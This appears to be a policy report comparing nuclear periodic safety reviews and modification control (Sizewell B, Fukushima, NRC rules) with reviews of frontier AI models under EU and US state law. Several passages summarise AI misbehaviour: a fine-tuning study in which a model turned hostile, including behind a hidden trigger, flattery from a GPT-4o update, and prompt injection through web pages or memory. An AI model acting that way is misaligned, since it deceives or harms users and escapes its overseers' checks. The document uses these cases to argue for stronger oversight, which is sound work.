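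An incident at Torness, a gas-cooled plant in Scotland, shows how late corrective work can weaken a plant's defences. In November 2023, after a planned shutdown, four of the eight machines that circulate cooling gas through one of its reactors initially failed to run as intended. The others kept the reactor cool enough. Investigators found that EDF had not promptly carried out corrective actions after a similar event earlier that year, according to *The United Kingdom’s Tenth National Report* (2026), which ONR wrote for the government's energy department, DESNZ. Those actions came from an incident investigation, not a PSR, but delaying actions from either leaves a known weakness in place.

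### ONR's decision and the work since

ONR told EDF to resubmit two reports, on deterministic safety analysis and on hazards. ONR said it must accept both before it can judge EDF's claim that the plant can operate safely until 2035. It also concluded that EDF's arrangements for periodic review did not satisfy the site licence. EDF had to produce an improvement plan by 31 July 2025, and ONR intends to inspect by January 2028 how EDF deals with shortfalls. The next full review keeps its original dates, with submission due in January 2034 and a decision in January 2035.

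The reactor kept running because neither EDF nor ONR had identified an immediate danger, and ONR trusted EDF's procedure for handling any errors that the extra work might reveal. These grounds give weaker assurance than a successful review would. The fault studies inspector, for example, had assessed EDF's review but not the underlying safety case, so the lack of a known danger was partly due to the limits of what the inspector had examined.

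The decision letter, dated 28 January 2025, was also an enforcement letter, according to ONR's site report for the first quarter of that year (ONR, 2025). ONR's next five quarterly site reports do not mention the resubmission. The report for April to June 2025 mentions the PSR only to note that EDF had not fully considered how the job of leading it contributes to nuclear safety (ONR, 2025).

Inspectors did return to some related subjects. In late 2025 ONR gave a green rating, meaning no formal action, to a system that includes the feedwater purification plant, which the chemistry inspector had marked for follow-up (ONR, 2026). In early 2026 it gave the same rating to the maintenance of several structures, including the sea defences (ONR, 2026). The maintenance rating does not settle how large a flood EDF should prepare for, because a well-maintained sea wall can still be too low.

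From April to June 2026, ONR concentrated on work during a refuelling shutdown (ONR, 2026). Inspectors also looked at metal fatigue caused by the reactor's operating environment, the subject of one of the 2025 findings. They judged that EDF was adequately managing the forms of degradation it had identified (ONR, *Consent to Start up the Sizewell B Reactor*, 2026).

The PSR itself still needed work in October 2026, more than twenty months after ONR's decision. In his annual report, the Chief Nuclear Inspector listed "the need for periodic safety review improvements at Sizewell B" among the reasons the industry needed stronger and more sustained delivery, as quoted in nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026).

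Meanwhile, the government and EDF had agreed terms to run the plant until 2055. EDF will spend £800 million on refurbishment over 15 years, including new monitoring systems, pipework, valves and pumps, according to World Nuclear News' *Sizewell B lifetime extension terms agreed to 2055* (2026). ONR has no formal role in choosing a plant's closing date, but it agreed to review EDF's technical work on the extension. The later date should affect the PSR, since EDF would need to reconsider any improvement it had rejected because the plant was due to close in 2035.

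### Graphite that cracks between reviews

Britain's eight operating gas-cooled reactors have cores made of graphite bricks. The graphite slows neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue, and the bricks form channels for fuel, control rods and cooling gas. Years of radiation weaken and crack the bricks, and EDF cannot replace a core. Enough cracking could distort the channels, making it harder to insert the control rods or cool the fuel.

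EDF therefore cannot wait until the next PSR to check the graphite. It inspects the channels during shutdowns and compares the condition of the bricks with what the safety case allows. DESNZ lists graphite cracking among the problems for which EDF must produce enhanced safety cases, acceptable to ONR, to keep the reactors running.

Ageing graphite has already changed how EDF runs its plants. EDF has developed tools to cut graphite samples from the control rod channels at Hartlepool and Heysham 1. At Heysham 2 and Torness, where damaged graphite has produced debris in the core, it now refuels only after shutting down and depressurising the reactor. DESNZ attributes these changes to the management of ageing graphite, not to a PSR.

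Hartlepool and Heysham 1 started up in 1983, and their owner originally expected to close them in 2008. In May 2025 the estimated closing date was 2027, but they are now due to run until March 2028, according to nuclear-news' *Sizewell B nuclear power plant granted a 20-year life extension* (2026). That would be 45 years of operation instead of 25. EDF recognises an appreciable risk that technical or commercial problems will force its gas-cooled reactors to close early. It has already prepared safety cases for removing the fuel, and ONR assessed those for Hartlepool and Heysham 1 in January 2025.

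ONR increased its scrutiny of Hartlepool in March 2025, partly because of concerns, not specific to graphite, about how EDF was producing the safety cases on which this approach depends. It increased its scrutiny again in March 2026. EDF reported 36 incidents at the plant between January 2025 and May 2026, 35 of which had no safety significance (Pashby, 2026, *Thirty six incidents reported at Hartlepool nuclear power plant since 2025*). ONR still considers Hartlepool safe to operate.

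The graphite cores show that a ten-year review is too slow for ageing that can use up the safety margin sooner. Frequent inspection works for the cores because EDF knows what to measure and has set limits in advance. It would not reveal damage that nobody had thought to look for, which is one reason to keep the broader review as well.

### Upgrading 32 French reactors

France has used PSRs for a much larger programme. In February 2021 its nuclear regulator, then called ASN, set conditions for EDF to run its 32 reactors of 900 megawatts beyond forty years. ASN wanted EDF to bring them closer to the safety level of the EPR, the newest French design. The improvements include ways to spread out and cool a molten core so that it does not break through the concrete beneath the reactor.

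ASN first assessed what the 32 reactors had in common, and left each one's specific features to an individual review. This is efficient for a fleet built to similar designs, but slow. The first reactor, Tricastin 1, had its fourth ten-yearly shutdown in 2019, before ASN had set the common conditions, and the individual reviews run until 2031. EDF can also finish some improvements several years after a reactor's shutdown. On a ten-year cycle, Tricastin 1 will be due for its fifth review in about 2029, before the last of the reactors has completed its fourth.

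The French programme is good evidence that a regulator can use a periodic safety review to demand major changes to old reactors. An operator acting alone would have had little commercial reason to equip forty-year-old plants for an accident that will probably never happen.

### The tsunami warning at Fukushima Daiichi

Japanese operators had reviewed their plants every ten years since the 1990s, but these reviews did not prevent the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. The plant's designers had assumed a tsunami of about 3 metres, and the operator, TEPCO, had raised this estimate to about 6 metres by 2009. The ground around reactors 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level, so they were safe according to TEPCO's official figures.

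Other evidence pointed to a much larger wave. In 2002 a Japanese government earthquake panel concluded that a major tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, off the country's Pacific coast. In 2008 TEPCO assumed such an earthquake in the sea near the plant and calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. The calculation was part of a separate recheck of earthquake safety that the regulator had ordered in 2006.

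TEPCO's managers doubted the assumption and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study it. Checking a disputed estimate was reasonable, but they did nothing to protect the plant in the meantime. They could have made the emergency generator and switchgear rooms watertight, for instance, without waiting to decide on a new sea wall. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of roughly 14 to 15 metres flooded the site and cut off almost all emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

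The independent commission set up by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made in its 2012 report and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. In *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the IAEA concluded that nobody had reassessed the plant's vulnerability to external hazards systematically and comprehensively during its lifetime. It also found that Japan's rules fell short of international practice on PSRs and on re-evaluating hazards. The regulator had not required TEPCO to act promptly on the higher estimates.

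A more demanding PSR might have forced TEPCO to compare its tsunami estimate with the earthquake panel's evidence years earlier. But once TEPCO had its own calculation, a better review in the next cycle would have come too late. TEPCO should have been required to tell the regulator at once and to take temporary precautions while experts argued about the figure.

External hazards were also a weak part of the Sizewell B review, fourteen years after Fukushima. ONR found no immediate safety concern, but the weakness suggests that operators find it easier to review what they can inspect than to reopen an old estimate of a very rare event.

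### Whether reviews make plants safer

In the UK's national report, DESNZ says PSRs "have produced, and continue to produce, worthwhile improvements to safety". The report's examples give this only modest support. Of the 13 upgrade programmes it lists for British reactors, it explicitly attributes one to a PSR, a system at Heysham 2 and Torness that limits the damage if water leaks into the reactor. It attributes most of the others to ageing, incidents or experience abroad.

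The list probably understates what reviews contribute. It contains only examples, and two more upgrades came at least partly from safety assessments, which may have fed into a PSR or resulted from one. A review can also set a deadline for fixing a known problem or show that several small weaknesses are related. But ONR wrote the report to show that Britain complies with an international convention, so it is not an independent test of whether PSRs work.

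Accident statistics cannot provide that test either. Suppose a reactor without PSRs would have a severe accident once every 10,000 years on average. Britain's nine operating reactors would then have 0.009 expected severe accidents in a decade. If PSRs halved the risk, that figure would fall to 0.0045, but Britain would almost certainly have no severe accident in either case. Across 400 reactors worldwide, the rate would fall from one accident every 25 years to one every 50, and detecting that difference would take many decades.

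There is also no good comparison group. The United States relies on continuous oversight instead of ten-yearly PSRs, but American reactors also differ from European ones in design, ownership and regulation. There appears to be no controlled study of PSRs and accident rates, and it is hard to see how anyone could run one.

Nobody knows how many accidents PSRs have prevented, so the case for them rests mainly on engineering judgement. They make operators look for problems and have led to real upgrades. Researchers could more easily measure whether reviews find weaknesses before an incident exposes them, and whether operators fix those weaknesses on time. Sizewell B would do fairly well at finding weaknesses early but badly at fixing them on time.

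### Consequences for AI reviews

None of these nuclear sources discusses general-purpose AI, so the lessons drawn here are this report's own. An AI developer could build up a backlog much as EDF did, but it would be easier to lose track of because most models are retired before a two-year deadline for improvements would expire. If a reviewer's finding applied only to the named model, the developer could close it by retiring that model, even if the successor had the same weakness. Each finding should therefore be tied to the hazard or safeguard it concerns. Before each release, the developer would have to list the open findings and show that any it wanted to drop no longer applied.

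Reviewers of an AI model would also depend on the developer's candour. EDF's internal reviewers supported a PSR that failed in three subjects, and ONR discovered the failures by asking for evidence that EDF could not produce. There is no sign that EDF was hiding anything. TEPCO held back a calculation for almost three years, which would have been much harder for an outsider to detect. Reviewers would need to see the developer's raw test results, including abandoned tests and results that its managers considered unrealistic. Staff would also need a safe way to report results that the company had left out.

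Suppose an internal test suggests that a model can give useful help with making a dangerous virus, but the developer's experts disagree about whether the test is realistic. The developer should tell the regulator, if there is one, and restrict the relevant requests while it investigates. If the result turned out to be wrong, some legitimate researchers would have lost access for a few weeks. Designing a better test first could take three months, by which time the developer might have released another model.

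A regulator would have to decide in advance what happens when a review fails or runs late. ONR let Sizewell B continue operating because it knew of no immediate danger. That default is riskier for an AI model because reviewers have far less experience of how such systems fail. Buhl and colleagues propose a presumption of danger, which would reverse this default. As a middle course, the regulator could let existing users keep the model but stop the developer from adding tools, weakening safeguards or opening it to more people until the developer had fixed the review.

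Developers could also copy EDF's preparations for early closure. Before releasing a model, a developer could work out how to withdraw it safely, which customers would need a replacement and which older model could take over. Withdrawing the model would then be less disruptive, so the developer would find it easier to act on bad news.

Even with these measures, AI reviews would probably perform worse than nuclear ones at first. Sizewell B had a licensed operator with decades of experience and a regulator that could send specialists in 15 subjects and stop the reactor. The review still missed important work, and some improvements were years late. An AI developer that reviewed itself, with no outside body able to demand evidence or enforce deadlines, would have fewer ways to discover the same failures.

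## How changes are controlled between reviews

In its draft guide, the IAEA calls routine reviews of a plant's operation, together with special reviews after major events, "the primary means of ensuring safety". A periodic safety review (PSR) was not meant to catch each change as it happens. If an operator plans to fit the wrong valve, its ordinary procedures should reveal the mistake before anyone installs the valve.

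An AI developer that copied only the PSR would therefore leave out the part of the nuclear system that deals with most changes.

### Layers of review at a British plant

Modification control is the procedure for classifying a proposed change by its safety importance and deciding what justification and approval it needs. British operators apply it before making any change that may affect safety.

ONR also expects an interim review every one to three years, depending on the facility, to check the combined effect of recent changes. The operator should at least consider the number of modifications since the last review, their importance for safety, changes to the organisation, incidents and operating experience. The interval can vary if the operator takes account of the number of changes. One of ONR's findings at Sizewell B was partly about EDF's lack of interim reviews.

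An operator can do much of the work of a PSR in these smaller reviews, which reveals problems earlier and spreads the cost over time. ONR still requires the ten-yearly review because the operator must show that the plant will be safe for the next ten years, and separate reviews are unlikely to show this on their own.

A serious event should prompt a reactive review. ONR tells inspectors to check that an operator's arrangements include these reviews, as well as short-term reviews and full PSRs. ONR can also order a review itself.

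### How an operator approves a change

Licence Condition 22 requires the operator to control "any modification or experiment" that may affect safety. Under ONR's *LC22*, a guide for inspectors updated in April 2026, a modification can be a repair, a new procedure, a software update or a change to the safety case itself. An experiment can be any non-routine test, and the guide also lists workarounds by operators and the planned disabling of an interlock, a device that blocks unsafe actions.

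Suppose an operator wants to replace the controller on an emergency cooling pump with a newer digital one. It first classifies the change by asking what could happen if its engineers designed or installed the controller badly and no other safety system helped. ONR describes four categories that an operator might use:

| Category | Worst result if the change goes wrong | ONR's usual role |
|---|---|---|
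| 1 or A | A significant hazard off the site, such as a radiation dose above 5 millisieverts | Approves the change in advance |
| 2 or B | A significant hazard on the site but a low one outside it | Receives information about the change |
| 3 or C | A minor hazard inside a building | Not normally involved |
| 4 or D | At most, a hazard confined to the immediate work area | Not normally involved |

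A change also belongs in the top category if it would significantly alter the principles behind the safety case.

Engineers have to ignore the plant's other layers of protection at this stage. If they assumed that the backup pump would work, almost any change to the main pump would look minor. ONR allows a limited exception for existing safety systems that have proved effective and that the change clearly does not affect.

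The operator then writes a justification, which for the new controller would cover how the pump performs in normal operation and during faults, whether the controller could disturb other equipment, and whether staff would have to work differently. The operator also reviews experience with similar controllers and the effect on any other safety case that relies on the pump.

People who did not develop the proposal review it next. ONR notes that weak internal challenge has contributed to major accidents. More important changes go to the company's nuclear safety committee and, where required, to ONR. After finishing its own review, the operator must allow time for ONR's assessment.

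Once the operator has approved the change, its engineers may carry it out in stages, stopping at agreed points until someone authorises them to continue. ONR can require its own consent before a stage starts, and can order the operator to halt the work. A register of current and planned modifications helps the operator avoid making conflicting changes to the same equipment.

Finally, the operator updates the safety case, operating limits, drawings, maintenance schedules and training, preferably before normal operation resumes. Inspectors count the modifications that are physically complete but not formally closed. A large number may indicate wider problems with training or management.

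An operator could try to avoid scrutiny by splitting a Category 1 change into several Category 3 ones. ONR tells inspectors to look for this, and suggests a master proposal covering all the stages where necessary. Temporary changes follow the same procedure. The operator should label them, set a time limit and confirm afterwards that the plant is back in its approved state, so that a forgotten bypass doesn't become permanent without approval.

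### The American system

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses four controls in place of ten-yearly PSRs. It oversees plants continuously, applies one rule to changes that operators make and another to changes that the NRC demands, and reviews ageing when an operator wants to renew its licence.

Under the Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC runs a basic inspection programme at each plant and sends operators assessment letters every year. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) also lists programmes for identifying events that could have led to a severe accident, collecting operating experience and dealing with safety issues common to many plants.

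The rule on operators' own changes is section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It depends on the final safety analysis report, in which the operator describes the plant and shows how it would withstand accidents. As the rule stood on 9 July 2026 in the eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, the online edition of the regulations, an operator needs a licence amendment if a change affects the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria. These cover a change that would:

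- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed, or in its consequences;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction, or in the consequences if it does;
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result from any already analysed;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material;
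- depart from the method that the operator used to analyse safety.

If none of these applies, the operator can make the change without the NRC's approval. It must keep a written explanation of its decision and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every two years.

Operators first screen out changes that could not affect a safety function. A change may need evaluation even if the report doesn't mention the part. The NRC (1999) explained the current rule with the example of a pump whose bearings do not appear in the report. If new bearings could affect how the pump performs, the operator must evaluate them.

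The earlier wording required approval if a change "may" increase the probability of an accident. The NRC concluded that a strict reading created a lot of work with no clear safety benefit. It had judged accident frequencies in broad classes and set cautious limits, so a minimal increase would not alter its reasons for granting the licence.

Without the last criterion, which covers methods, an operator could adopt a more lenient calculation, update its report, and then use the new calculation to show that a risky change needed no approval.

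In July 2026 the NRC proposed to loosen parts of the rule. Under the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, an operator could use numerical estimates of risk to show that an increase in accident frequency or equipment failure was minimal, including estimates of how often the reactor core would be damaged and how often a large amount of radioactive material would escape early. The operator would still have to preserve safety margins and independent layers of protection, and the other criteria would remain. The operator could also change some methods of analysis without approval if the NRC had already approved its programme for checking that such methods are credible. The public had until 31 August to comment, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

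Under the backfit rule, section 50.109, the NRC generally has to show that a new requirement for a licensed plant would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the cost, unless the plant needs the change to comply with existing requirements or to provide adequate protection. Under British law, the operator must justify refusing an improvement. If nobody can estimate the benefit well, an operator may therefore have to make the improvement in Britain but not in the United States.

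Licence renewal comes closest to a PSR in timing, but its scope is much narrower. The applicant must show that it will manage ageing so that equipment continues to perform its intended functions, consistent with the current licensing basis. It does not have to compare the whole plant with modern standards. Renewals last up to 20 years, and the NRC has proposed extending this to 40.

### Whether the American system is equivalent

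The argument for the American system is that a regulator should deal with a problem when it appears, not at the next ten-year review. The NRC has done this for some important hazards. It learned from experience and studies, without needing a PSR, of the danger when a plant loses all alternating-current power or a reactor fails to shut down automatically when it should, and it made rules for both.

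The IAEA accepts continuous programmes if they are rigorous enough and meet the objectives of a PSR. It also sees an advantage in them, because the operator can improve safety steadily and avoid having to make many improvements at once. A continuous programme might have helped EDF at Sizewell B, where improvements from one PSR were still unfinished at the next. The hardest PSR objective for the American system to meet may be finding out how far a plant conforms to current standards.

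Critics can answer that many separate programmes do not amount to a comprehensive review, which is why the IAEA wants PSRs. An American operator might pass its inspections, evaluate every modification correctly and manage ageing well without anyone comparing the whole plant with one built today.

The NRC partly accounts for the cumulative effect of changes through probabilistic risk assessment, which it describes as a holistic assessment of plant safety. A plant-wide risk model can combine the effects of a weaker pump and a less reliable power supply, even if the operator made the two changes years apart. It is less useful for effects that are hard to quantify, such as the loss of experienced staff. The American system therefore looks strong on individual changes and known hazards, but it is harder to show that it is equivalent to a periodic safety review for old standards and weaknesses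 that nobody has thought to model.

The American approach is attractive for AI because it does not depend on a long review. But it requires a detailed description of the approved system and a regulator that inspects the system all year round, and few AI developers are subject to anything similar. A developer that adopted only the freedom to make minor changes without approval would leave out the description and inspection that the approach relies on.

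### Sorting changes to an AI model

The British categories rank a change by the worst that could happen if it were made badly and no other safeguard worked, and AI developers can rank changes to their models the same way. The table below is this report's own attempt to do so for a frontier model that could give serious help with a biological attack if its safeguards failed. Category 1 covers changes that could cause catastrophic harm, and Category 4 covers changes that could not affect safety.

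| Change | What could go wrong | Starting category |
|---|---|---|
| New weights from a new training run | The model has dangerous abilities or aims that earlier versions lacked | 1 |
| Fine-tuning, or further training on a limited set of examples | The model stops refusing dangerous requests, or its behaviour changes in unrelated areas | 1, until broad tests support a lower category |
| A changed system prompt, the standing instructions for every conversation | The model ignores a limit or misreads an instruction in all conversations at once | 2, or 1 if the prompt contains an important safety limit |
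| A new tool | The model carries out a harmful action instead of only describing it | 1 if the tool can run code or control other systems, otherwise usually 2 |
| Memory between conversations | A mistake or an attacker's hidden instruction affects later conversations | 2, or 1 if the model can also take serious actions |
| A relaxed filter | Users receive help that the filter used to block | 1 for weapons, perhaps 3 for swearing |
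| A new typeface in the chat window | Nothing that affects safety | 4 |

The British question, applied strictly, would put almost every change to such a model in Category 1, because without working safeguards the model could give dangerous help whatever its system prompt said about tone. ONR's exception for proven, unaffected safety systems would therefore matter more for AI than for reactors. A developer changing the system prompt could count a separate filter as a safeguard if it had tested the filter under attack and the new prompt did not alter what the filter had to recognise. A prompt that made the model answer in verse might fail the second condition, because the filter's designers may have tested it only on ordinary prose.

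The American criteria are useful when a change mainly introduces a new kind of failure. If a model is given a web browser, for example, an attacker could hide instructions in a web page, and the model might follow them. This would be a new type of accident for a model that previously read only what its user typed, so the change would need approval even if the model were no more likely to answer dangerous questions and every existing test result stayed the same.

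The criterion on methods would also apply. A developer might replace a difficult test for dangerous abilities with an easier one, then find that its next model passes. If the new test were itself treated as a change, the developer would have to justify it first, ideally by running both tests on the old and new models.

The NRC also worried that if operators evaluated several changes together, one change might offset another and the package would appear to need no approval. An AI developer could similarly release a more dangerous model with a stricter filter and claim that the risk had not changed. Even if that were true, safety would then depend on the stricter filter. Relaxing it later should therefore be a Category 1 change, even if an earlier model had been safe without it.

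Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them. The NRC calls it a "de facto" change when a plant turns out to differ from its safety analysis report. The operator can no longer seek approval in advance, so it must evaluate the difference before closing the matter. An AI developer would be in the same position if it found that a released model could do something its safety case ruled out. Correcting that claim in the safety case would not be enough, because other parts of the argument might depend on it.

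### Small edits with wide effects

Nuclear engineers can usually classify a change before they analyse it in detail because they know, for example, what a pump is connected to. AI developers often cannot do this for a change to a model's weights, because training on one narrow task can alter behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

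A developer using the British categories might have thought this fine-tuning could affect only the quality of the model's code. The developer would then have misjudged both how serious the change was and which behaviour to test.

The researchers also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code with requests that gave a legitimate reason for it, such as a computer security class. Neither produced the broad change. In the second case, only the apparent purpose of the code differed, so a procedure that classified fine-tuning by the number of examples or the subject of the data would have treated the harmful and harmless versions alike.

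In another experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. Its broader misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger. A developer that tested the model without the trigger could have concluded that the fine-tuning was harmless.

The researchers chose both the training data and the main questions to study a particular effect, so the results do not mean that most fine-tuning is dangerous, and 20% is not an estimate of how often ordinary users would see the effect. But the results are a good reason to make classification provisional. After any change to the weights, the developer should run a broad set of tests, including in areas the change was not supposed to affect, and only then decide whether a lower category is justified. This reverses the usual nuclear order, in which the category determines how much analysis the operator does.

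Changes to prompts and tools are easier to reverse than training, and developers can often see exactly which words or permissions they have changed. They still cannot tell from the change alone how it will affect the model's behaviour. A new instruction to "be more helpful" might improve answers about cooking and also make the model less likely to refuse a dangerous request, so the developer would have to test both.

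### When minor changes add up

Risk can accumulate even if reviewers classify every change correctly. Suppose a developer makes ten changes to a model, each of which raises the risk of serious harm by 5%, and reviewers judge every change minor. The increases compound, so after ten changes the risk is 1.05^10, or about 1.63, times its original level.

At the same rate, the risk would double after 15 changes. A nuclear operator making two such changes a year would reach that point in seven and a half years, while an AI developer making one a week would reach it in less than four months.

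The calculation assumes that each change has the same effect whatever came before it. Some later changes will reduce risk, so the total may be lower. It could also be much higher if changes interact. A relaxed filter and a tool that runs code might each be acceptable alone but dangerous together. Ten changes make 45 pairs, and a reviewer who looks only at the latest change may consider none of them.

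The American rule addresses part of this problem by requiring operators to compare each proposed change with the plant as it now is, including recent changes not yet in the published safety report. This gives reviewers accurate information, but it also makes each small increase part of the starting point for the next.

Nuclear operators have fixed limits for some quantities. During the 1999 revision, the NRC proposed several definitions of a minimal increase in accident consequences, and most commenters preferred one based on 10% of the difference between the calculated dose and the limit. If an operator used up a tenth of the remaining margin with each change, ten changes would leave about 35% (0.9^10) of the original margin, and the dose would still be below the limit. AI developers rarely have a comparable limit on overall risk, so there is no set point at which repeated small increases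 must stop.

Small increases are also hard to measure. Suppose a model gives harmful help in 1% of test conversations, and a change raises this to 1.05%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 640,000 test conversations with each version. After ten changes that each raised the rate by the same proportion, it would be about 1.63%, and about 5,100 conversations with each version would be enough to detect the difference from the original. A developer that compared each version only with the previous one could therefore miss a trend that a much smaller comparison with an older version would reveal.

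Changes to a model can cause problems in combination. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. The new version flattered users and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have caused the flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release specifically measured flattery.

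An interim review for AI should therefore compare the whole current system with the last version that reviewers examined in full, using the tools, memory, prompts and filters that users have. The developer would need to keep the older version available for testing. The developer should schedule the review by the number and importance of changes as well as by the calendar, as ONR allows nuclear operators to do. Ten minor changes might be enough to require a review, even within a month. Some reviewers should be people who did not approve the individual changes, since those who did have already concluded that each was harmless.

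## Review cycles that already apply to frontier AI models

European and American rules already call for developers of frontier AI models to review their safety procedures at least once a year, and some reports are due every three or six months. A nuclear operator carries out a periodic safety review (PSR) only about every ten years. But the AI rules mostly concern new models and the developer's written procedures. None of them clearly obliges a developer to check an older model still in use against current standards and make every reasonably practicable improvement.

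### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", which mainly means the most advanced models. A company can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that covers severe risks. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

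Under the Code, a company writes one framework for managing severe risks across all its models, and a Model Report for each model. Once it has a model on the market, it must assess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has good reason to think that the framework has become inadequate or that its staff are not following it. A serious incident, a near miss or a weakened safeguard could be such a reason.

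In the yearly assessment, the company records any failures to follow the framework since the last assessment, then considers whether its procedures suit the models it expects to develop and offer over the next 12 months. A PSR also has a forward-looking part, but it covers ten years.

The Model Report is closer to a safety case. The company has to explain why the model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would stop being valid. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case asked for much the same. The company must update the report if something materially undermines the explanation, for example if:

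- one of the stated conditions comes about;
- the model's abilities or behaviour change materially, perhaps because of further training, a new tool or more computing power for each answer;
- people start to use the model in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one, including a competitor's;
- much better tests become available, or new evidence suggests that the original assessment was wrong.

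If the company is changing the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. For other triggers it has "a reasonable amount of time", which the Code does not define.

A company must also update the report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. No update is required if the model has not changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model closely resembles one the company has already assessed.

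In these checks, both the company's own staff and independent evaluators normally test the model, and the Commission's AI Office receives the report. The Code suggests that testers need at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most risks. The earlier calculation allowed 27 days to review a single model, so a company could meet the Code's standard for testing and still have little time to act on the results before the next version.

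The AI Office does not have to approve a model before release. Under the Code, a company may send its full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends a shorter report at once. Similarly, a nuclear plant normally keeps running while the regulator reads the operator's review, although a new reactor cannot start without permission.

If the company finds the risks unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. It must also restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". A company may legally depart from the Code if it complies with the AI Act in other ways. If it breaks the Act, it can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules became enforceable for new models in 2026 and will become enforceable for models already on the market in 2027, according to SCL's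 *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI that share much of their wording. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in January 2027, but its main review duties start a year later.

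The review duties are almost identical in California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A large developer must review its safety framework at least once a year. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

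The quarterly summaries matter because a developer may use a powerful model for months before the public sees it. But the summaries cover only assessments the developer has chosen to make, and the public does not receive them.

None of the three state laws defines "substantially modified". Each requires the developer to describe in its own framework how it decides what qualifies. A developer could therefore write a narrow definition, follow it and release many small changes without another report. A nuclear operator also classifies its own modifications, but its regulator can inspect the classification and stop the work.

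The laws also apply only to catastrophic risks. In New York and Illinois, this means a material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model escaping control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight. A review could satisfy these laws and still leave out a model that harmed thousands of people one at a time.

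Both laws define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer with a more efficient training method could therefore produce a more dangerous model that the laws did not cover. To deal with this problem, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires a state department to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. This is a periodic review of the law itself, like the EU's ten-yearly assessment of national nuclear rules.

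### The Illinois audit

The states differ most in who checks the developer's work. California and New York receive reports but do not require an outside audit. An earlier version of California's bill would have required yearly audits from 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025), and New York also dropped its audit requirement (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Illinois kept its audit requirement, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call a significant step beyond the other two states.

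From January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

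An Illinois audit would probably reveal that a developer had skipped its own tests or left nobody in charge of safety, but it might not reveal that the tests were poor. The auditor has to ask whether the developer described and followed its procedures, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. At Sizewell B, by contrast, ONR could reject part of EDF's review because it lacked a comparison with modern standards. The audit provisions also set no deadline for acting on the auditor's recommendations, whereas ONR set deadlines for EDF and still had trouble getting the work done.

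The penalties are small for large developers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for failure to update a framework, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same figures for Illinois. A large developer has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a first fine would be at most 0.2% of its revenue. Bad publicity may be a stronger incentive than the fines. None of the three laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, though some bills in the US Congress would.

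New York's law turns a large developer's promises into legal duties, because the attorney general can act if the developer fails to comply with its own framework. A developer that promised to retest its older models every six months would have to do so, but it could avoid the risk of a fine by promising less.

### The companies' own frameworks

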